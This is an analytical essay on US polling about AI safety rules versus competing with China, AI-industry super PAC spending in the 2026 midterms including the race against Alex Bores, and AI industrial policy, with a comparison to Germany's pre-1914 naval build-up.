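In spring 2025, Gallup asked about both the goal and the trade-offs it would involve. It worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the National Security Commission on AI closed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters similar questions from 23 to 28 March 2025. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes that survey.

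| Survey | The lead on its own | The lead or speed against rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 79% say it is important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries | 80% would keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly"; 9% would put speed first |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | A majority want to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development | A majority want stricter rules even if American companies become less competitive |

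A politician could quote the middle column to justify racing and the right-hand column to justify regulation. If Gallup put both questions to everyone, at least 59% of Americans must have given both answers, because 79% and 80% add up to 159%. The two answers are compatible because Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed, and someone may expect the United States to stay ahead even at a slower pace.

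Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 and made them choose between stricter AI rules, even if those might hand the lead to China, and keeping the lead. A majority chose the rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even with the risk of losing the lead.

Other pollsters got similar answers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" may have raised support for the first option. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which respondents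 rated each priority separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

People seem to support AI rules even after hearing a good case against them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, giving them a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking for a decision (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% then favoured requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use.

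All these trade-offs are hypothetical, and a lost lead in AI is hard to picture, whereas Americans in 1957 knew the Soviet Union had already launched Sputnik. A Chinese system that visibly outclassed every American one might change opinion quickly, and no survey taken beforehand can measure by how much.

Voters can picture the data centres that AI competition requires, and many who want the United States to lead evidently don't want to live near them. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 61% of registered voters said they dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% said they like them. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them.

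Voters are more willing to support competition when someone else bears the cost. In the American Compass survey, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales of AI chips to China, a policy that costs chipmakers money but requires little of most voters. The question included a statement that the United States was far ahead in chips and described arguments on both sides.

Fear of AI need not lead to restraint in its military use, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. The researchers expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of these uses, but those people tended to be more supportive. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also want their own side to have it. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall found that 87% of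 Americans thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely.

### Agreements with other countries

A politician who proposes an international limit on AI can point to high public support. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 77% of 2,509 adults surveyed in February 2026 favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. From 27 May to 25 June, the Program surveyed 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and found at least 70% support in each.

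Support is much lower when the question offers independence as the alternative. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans chose independence. Some Republicans therefore seem to like both the idea of a treaty and the idea of acting alone, and a campaign could appeal to either preference.

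Americans who distrust China may still favor a deal with it. American Compass asked what President Trump should seek at his May 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping, and respondents preferred a deal to increase economic cooperation over a hard line by 66% to 12%. The survey classed 39% of respondents as strong hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales to China, and this group also preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%. But the question was about trade, while a treaty limiting AI would require Americans to trust China on security.

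There is some evidence that people in China also want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries whether they agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the statement is so general that supporters of light labelling rules and supporters of a moratorium could both agree with it.

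### Does mentioning China change minds?

An experiment can test the race narrative more directly than a poll, by showing it to some people and not to others. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in 2018 and published it the next year in a report on American attitudes to AI. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. The rest read one of three short news articles, which the researchers assigned at random:

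- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so people's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation.

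The article about staying ahead of China barely changed respondents' answers. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article also warned of war but didn't have that effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered more than the warning.

This result is weaker evidence against the race narrative's influence than it appears. Even the people who read no article had just learned of an arms race with China, so the experiment measured the effect of adding to that message, not of the message itself. The questions were also about military investment rather than rules for companies, and the experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT introduced most people to modern AI.

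No later randomised experiment seems to have tested whether mentioning China lowers support for regulating AI, but the two Fox News polls allow a rough comparison. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed, with staying ahead of countries like China given as the reason for speed, and about 80% chose caution. In May 2026, it asked them to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. The reported wording of that choice did not mention China, and 80% chose protection. The questions differed in other ways too, but mentioning China in the first did not produce a surge of support for speed.

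### Polls from groups with a stake

Several widely quoted polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, gave TIME a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people in which three-quarters of respondents from each party preferred a careful approach over being first. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens.

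Poll sponsors can influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers conduct their surveys. But the evidence that voters prefer caution does not depend on polls by groups that favour it. Fox News, AP-NORC and Gallup all found the same preference, and Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness, so it is unlikely to have designed a survey to undermine that goal. Support for an outright pause is less certain because the figure comes from a group that campaigned for one.

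### Why policy can still differ from majority opinion

The best-supported explanation is that AI matters less to voters than many other issues. In October 2026, Pew Research Center found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. An AP-NORC poll from the same autumn, described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, found that about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, half as many as said the same about living costs.

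People have opinions about AI, but they have long given other issues higher priority. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reports that regulating AI ranked eleventh of 15 priorities in a Morning Consult survey of 2,203 adults, conducted from 27 to 29 October 2023. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a later poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the previous year.

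Politicians can lose votes by siding with a majority if the minority cares more about the issue. Suppose 70,000 voters in a district want slower AI development and 30,000 want it faster. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second would switch their votes over it, a candidate who promises to slow down gains 1,400 votes and loses 3,000.

But the polls show no sign that American voters who want to race feel more strongly about AI than other voters. According to Pew Research Center, 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of supporters of Republicans, even though Republicans care more about an American lead. In votes alone, the domestic reward for competing looks small and may be negative. If the effect on votes is small either way, politicians are free to follow donors, party leaders or personal conviction.

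In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies experiment, Toscano and Stone (2026) tried to measure how candidates' positions on AI affect votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six mostly Republican states. Each person considered a candidate with a randomly chosen party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three randomly chosen positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

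Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Support for pre-emption, which would limit state regulation by having federal law override it, hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states but not elsewhere. In Democratic states, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported it. Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes goes further than their results. Their institute had publicly opposed pre-emption. People also tend to overstate how much an issue would affect their vote when an interviewer has just asked about it. None of the three positions involved China.

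Party cues could change these preferences. Many voters take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they already trust, and those politicians are still sending mixed signals on AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed from 17 February to 20 March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. When the survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, the partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 percentage points. If Republican leaders made opposition to AI rules a test of loyalty, that 53% might shrink. The 20-point party gap over the importance of an American lead could be an early sign of such cues, but Republicans may also have held that view before their leaders took up AI.

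Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Political scientists have found that American state legislators often believe their constituents are more conservative than they really are, and that senior congressional staff make large errors about opinion in their own districts. Staff seem to make these errors partly because they assume constituents share their own views, and contact with business groups may add to the errors.

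Whether the same happens with AI is uncertain. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April 2026 which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. AI also ranks low in voters' own answers, so the staff were probably about right.

Their judgement of salience does not show whether they know which policies voters prefer, and no published study seems to have asked legislators how many constituents would accept slower AI development or a smaller lead. Officials' own views have received more attention. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 mostly supported government oversight. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey of congressional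 aides in which 77% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats said that government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. If anything, aides who assumed that voters agreed with them would therefore overestimate the demand for rules.

Business contacts could lead officials to underestimate voters' willingness to go more slowly on AI. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how governments consult citizens about AI, officials struggling to understand the technology tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it. These officials may hear a lot about falling behind China and very little from the four in five voters who would accept slower development.

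## Campaign money and the 2026 US elections

Even if a position on AI changes few votes by itself, donors can reward or punish the politicians who take it. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks with money from the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides of the fight over regulation, mostly through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Most of the candidates the networks backed won, largely in seats that were never in doubt, but the industry lost the contested general election on which it spent the most.

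### How money can work without changing many votes

Donors get the most for their money in primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Many congressional districts lean so far toward one party that its primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do can't choose by party label, so advertising can help an unknown candidate a lot. Suppose 40,000 people vote in the dominant party's primary and 300,000 in the general election. Advertisements that sway 1,000 voters would affect 2.5% of the primary vote but only about 0.3% of the general election vote.

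Donors can also influence lawmakers with money they never spend. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that bases its donations on what both candidates promise. In one example, the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 in return for support and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if refused. Refusing would hurt the candidate as much as losing a $12,000 donation, so the group gets $12,000 worth of support for $2,000. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, since the group could still give the stronger one more.

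This could explain why industries spend so little on politics compared with what they get from it. The federal sugar programme was worth more than $1 billion to American producers in 1998, while the industry's political action committees gave $2.8 million over two years. The model predicts that a group with a single commercial interest will back only one side in a race and will give mainly to candidates who are likely to win easily. Records of House elections from 1984 to 1990 match both predictions. Chamon and Kaplan also find that limits on donations weaken the threat, so it should be stronger for super PACs, which face no limits.

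Many researchers doubt that donations have much influence. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) describes the view that any one donation is only loosely connected to an election result or a legislator's decision. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that many studies of votes in Congress find no clear effect from donations. Deterrence would explain that finding, because a successful threat leaves no donation to record. The lack of a record also makes the theory hard to disprove.

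A group also needs enough money to carry out its threats. With $50 million, it can threaten to spend $10 million against each of 100 legislators, provided no more than five defy it.

### The crypto industry's example

The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, registered in 2023 and drew money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to FactCheck.org's profile, *Fairshake*, the group spent more than $10 million in 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democratic Senate candidate in California. It reportedly saw her as a potential ally of Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of crypto. Porter did not reach the general election. The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror* quotes a person familiar with Fairshake on its message to politicians: "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

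After the campaign against Porter, 71 House Democrats voted for a Republican crypto bill. *Fairshake: Crypto Titans Use Old-School Dollars to Turn Tide in Congress* points out that they knew Fairshake was watching and could spend millions. Some may simply have liked the bill. Porter's defeat may also have had other causes. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that the pro-Israel group AIPAC gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting Adam Schiff, who won the seat.

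The AI industry borrowed crypto's method and some of its people. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, runs the AI network Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. But lawmakers who gave in to Fairshake risked little with voters, an advantage the AI industry lacks. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, whereas public anger about AI was growing faster than many politicians expected.

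### Two networks and their aims

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Main aim in law | One national framework instead of differing state rules | Stronger safeguards, with states free to act unless Congress passes adequate rules |
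| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

The political network Leading the Future began in August 2025. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that federal filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The network announced a higher figure, more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that this total includes affiliated groups, and NDTV Profit describes it as money committed, so some of it may not have arrived.

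Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed its gifts. By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei gave another $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. A restricted gift can still free other money for campaigns by paying for work that the group would otherwise have funded itself.

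The spending totals in the table, from NDTV Profit, add up to $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a much lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. The NDTV Profit totals probably also include state races, running costs and, for Public First, work by its nonprofit. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries and $10 million on the general election, which leaves $17 million of its total for other things. If the counts are comparable, Public First and all the smaller groups together spent about $42 million on congressional races, well below the $63 million Public First reports for itself.

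Other companies concentrated on the states. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, went into state races. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Nvidia also lobby between elections, and spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025.

The networks disagree less about regulation than their competing ads suggest. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children. Carson told CNBC that he would accept a federal law overriding state rules if it were comprehensive (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Public First also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that developers of advanced AI tell the authorities what they are doing.

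Candidates on the two sides differed over rules for American companies, but both groups accepted that the United States should stay ahead of China. Leading the Future promises in its mission statement to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The Texas Tribune (2026) found similar aims among Texas candidates whom Public First's committees supported. The Democrat Colin Allred wanted export controls on chips to help win the AI race, and the Republican Alex Mealer favoured American dominance over China.

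### Advertisements about other things

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future used separate committees to pay for an advertisement praising the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. One promoted the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy with a compliment from Trump.

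Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about whatever voters already cared about, such as immigration and economic opportunity. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes this strategy, which was also taken from crypto. The Gober advertisement praised technology investment in Texas as a way to "defeat China" but never named AI. American Mission accounted for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary, which he won.

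Because the advertisements avoided AI, a victory for one of these candidates is weak evidence of what voters want done about it, but the candidate still knows who paid for the ads. Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about how this spending affects policymakers. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thought that policymakers of all kinds might fear angering the industry. Brian Roberts, a professor of government, thought that the groups were picking "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them and who, as new members, might have little influence. Both could be right, since a group can help elect candidates who agree with it while also frightening policymakers it never spends money against.

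### The campaign against Alex Bores

The clearest attempt at deterrence was against Alex Bores, a New York state Assembly member and former Palantir data scientist who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that the legislature passed required companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. They also had to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of economic losses above $1 billion.

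In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, an open Manhattan seat that the primary winner would probably take. Leading the Future made him its first target the next month. Shortly after its advertisements began, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the RAISE Act. In December she signed a final version with lighter reporting requirements and smaller penalties. The timing fits the idea that the group's campaign frightened officials, but the changes also brought the law closer to California's, and that may have been enough reason to make them.

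Leading the Future then supported the final law but kept attacking Bores. CNBC reported that the attacks continued largely because he had pushed for the tougher version. Since the argument over his bill was already finished, spending millions against him makes most sense as a message to other legislators.

The first television ad against Bores said the law would "crush innovation" and lead to job losses in New York. It also linked him to the convicted crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting him in 2022. The Los Angeles Times reports that another ad asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", so even the campaign against him treated AI safety as a good thing. Public First, unusually, talked about AI directly and presented his law as the reason to elect him.

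According to Stan, Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Reports from just before the vote put the combined total for both sides at about $15 million, but did not include the last of the spending. Other groups favouring AI regulation spent more than $3 million supporting Bores. On 23 June he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member who had also campaigned on AI safety.

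The $8 million attack on Bores does not obviously explain his defeat, because AI money favoured him by about two to one, and Lasher may have won for reasons unrelated to AI. The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel wrote in November 2025 that Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field when the group singled him out. Michigan Public likewise judged in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), published the day before the vote, that the heavy advertising had mainly raised his profile. A nervous legislator could still conclude from the race that writing an AI law brings an $8 million attack and the end of a congressional campaign.

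The result also did not give the industry a representative who opposed AI safety rules. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told Michigan Public that one junior member would matter little anyway. She thought the winning side would use its victory "as sort of a threat" to other candidates.

The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

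### Safe seats and contested ones in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (at least 85%, with two races undecided at the time), as did 10 of the 17 backed by its rival, Public First (59%).

The difference mostly reflects which races they chose. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. If 48 candidates each have a 90% chance of winning without the money, about 43 of them will win anyway. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyalty and improves a group's win record. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts the same strategy.

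By contrast, White's own headline result is that candidates with crypto and AI support lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and $74.7 million of the two industries' money went to the losing side. But about $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio Senate race. A selection from White, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) and *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) shows that the AI networks spent much less on contested seats.

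| Seat | Money from a network or a linked group | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Democrat |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, in the primary | Democrat |
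| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Republican, over an independent |

In these seats, Democrats won every race they contested against a Republican. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network backed the candidate, and Republicans backed by Public First were no more likely to win than those backed by Leading the Future.

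The largest of these bets was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. He had handpicked Graham for the race. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger online protections for children. As the seat began to look vulnerable, Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, joined American Mission in supporting Graham. Reports put the spending at either $4.1 million or $4.8 million, and the higher figure combines the two committees. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

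Her defeat shows that a late burst of AI money couldn't save a Republican in a very bad year for the party. It doesn't show that the money hurt her, although the nickname made her donors a campaign issue.

### Data centres and the exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% would oppose one in their own community. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. These results can be consistent with earlier polls that ranked AI well down voters' list of issues, because a voter can call many things a major factor. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher in November.

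Opposition to data centres also crossed party lines, but it did not always change how people voted. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most Republicans opposed having a new one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show which came first, because people already leaning toward a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's complaints about data centres.

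People gave mostly local reasons for their opposition. In the same survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction. These measures could slow American AI development if enough places adopt them, but a family worried about its water supply may accept the same data centre in another state. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may want retraining or a tax on AI companies. Neither concern implies support for a treaty under which the United States and China both limit AI development.

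The campaign offered only indirect evidence about the race narrative. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate where the party needed it to. This is her professional judgement, and many of the industry's own advertisements did not use the slogan.

Republicans had other reasons to lose. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races. To measure the effect of AI money, researchers would need to compare candidates with similar chances who did and did not receive it, but the networks did not choose candidates at random.

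### Whether lawmakers still have reason to be afraid

Fairshake's network spent more than $64 million in Ohio opposing Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and critic of crypto, and he won. The race had little to do with AI money, but it may have done the most to weaken the power of industry spending to deter lawmakers. White argues that they now have much less reason to fear the group. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be more afraid of going against voters on AI than of the industry's spending.

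Candidates who won also did not always agree with their funders. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal safeguards.

However, the industry can stop new rules without a majority. A bill must pass both chambers and escape a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few dozen friendly or cautious senators can block one. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million and, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, plans to spend again in 2028.

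Most of its defeats were in general elections, but members from safe districts have more to fear from primaries, where the industry did much better. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Many of the candidates it picked were also favourites, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can't know how much the money contributed to that record. Legislators have less to fear if they expect to receive money from a rival group. Bores received about $15 million from Public First, which could not afford to do the same for many others.

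## Industrial policy and the fight over regulation

AI companies can also win political support by becoming part of a government's economic plans. Governments use industrial policy, such as subsidies, tax breaks, tariffs and faster permits, to build up particular industries. The AI Now Institute describes an American AI industrial policy that combines investment, subsidies and export controls, justified by the argument that the dominant AI firms' success is in the national interest. The Biden administration attached some conditions to its support, such as security measures, and the Trump administration dropped them.

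Industrial policy creates groups that want it to continue. Once a subsidised chip factory opens, its workers, its suppliers and the local mayor all lose something if the money stops, so support for the subsidy can outlast the original reason for it.

The same imbalance affects safety rules. Suppose a rule would delay a company's new model by a month, costing it $500 million, and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is $1 billion, so the country gains from the rule. But that saving is about $3 per American, while the company could spend tens of millions of dollars fighting the rule and still save money if it won. Making the company liable for the accident would give it a reason to care about the expected saving too, but only up to the amount it could pay.

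### Logrolling and the German fleet

A single industry rarely has enough support to set national policy. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that narrow groups can overcome this by logrolling, or agreeing to back each other's favoured policies.

Suppose three groups each want a policy that would give them 6 but take 2 from each of the other two groups and 5 from the rest of the country. On its own, each policy has one group in favor and many opponents. If the groups combine all three policies, each group gains 6 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2. The rest of the country loses 15, so the country as a whole loses 9.

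Germany before the First World War is one of Snyder's main examples. In a passage quoted in Howl at Pluto's *Quote of the day* (2013), he describes how landowners got tariffs on imported grain, which antagonised Russia; the navy and heavy industry got a fleet, which antagonised Britain; and the army got an offensive war plan that ensured almost all of Europe would side against Germany. Snyder traces these policies to Germany's late and abrupt industrialisation, which left economic power with cartels whose investments were hard to move. Heavy industry also used its influence to block an alliance between workers and exporters, who might have favoured a less hostile policy.

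Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law doubled the number to 38 two years later. The 1898 law also committed the government to replacing each battleship automatically after 25 years, which gave shipyards and steelmakers a claim on future budgets.

Germany's fleet helped make an enemy of Britain but did little for the German army's plans. According to U.S. Naval Institute (2018), the General Staff regarded it as a drain on men and money, and the war plan that Germany activated in August 1914 included no naval operation. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the naval expansion, hoped for a decisive battle near the German coast, but the British saw no point in risking their ships there.

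Domestic support did not protect the fleet indefinitely, since Germany enlarged its army in 1912 largely at the navy's expense. As a commenter on Howl at Pluto points out, the political scientist John Mearsheimer denies that domestic politics drove Germany to war and calls the decision a calculated risk that almost succeeded. He could be right about 1914, but that would not explain why Germany had built so many battleships.

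### Does logrolling explain American AI policy?

Transformer lists the main measures in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up infrastructure projects and increasing government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. AI developers, construction firms and defence contractors could all find something in the plan to support, and the race narrative provided a single justification for all the measures.

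A government that sincerely believed in the AI race might have chosen the same measures without any bargaining, so the package's many beneficiaries don't prove it was a logroll. Better evidence would be a group backing a policy it disliked to get one it wanted, and there is little of that on record. Some of the officials may not have needed persuading. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

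The AI industry is also less united than Snyder's cartels. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, disagree over chip controls. Nvidia, an exporter, is one of the most influential companies in the US industry, whereas exporters were outside the German coalition.

### Subsidies, growth and share prices

The US government subsidized chipmaking for both security and domestic political reasons. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's advanced chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion in grants for factories in the United States and created a 25% tax credit. The act brought large projects to states including Arizona, Ohio and Texas.

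In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it and raised its tax credit to 35% that July. In August the administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants the company had not yet received, which gave the government a direct financial interest in Intel's success. This would fit the idea that subsidies build political support for their own continuation, but the continuing dependence on Taiwan could also explain it.

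Data centres gave politicians a reason to worry about the whole economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He warned that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. The figure spread through Washington and Wall Street, where it had more influence than his caveat. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes how Trump and his advisers took such figures as proof that AI was reviving the economy and that regulation must not get in its way.

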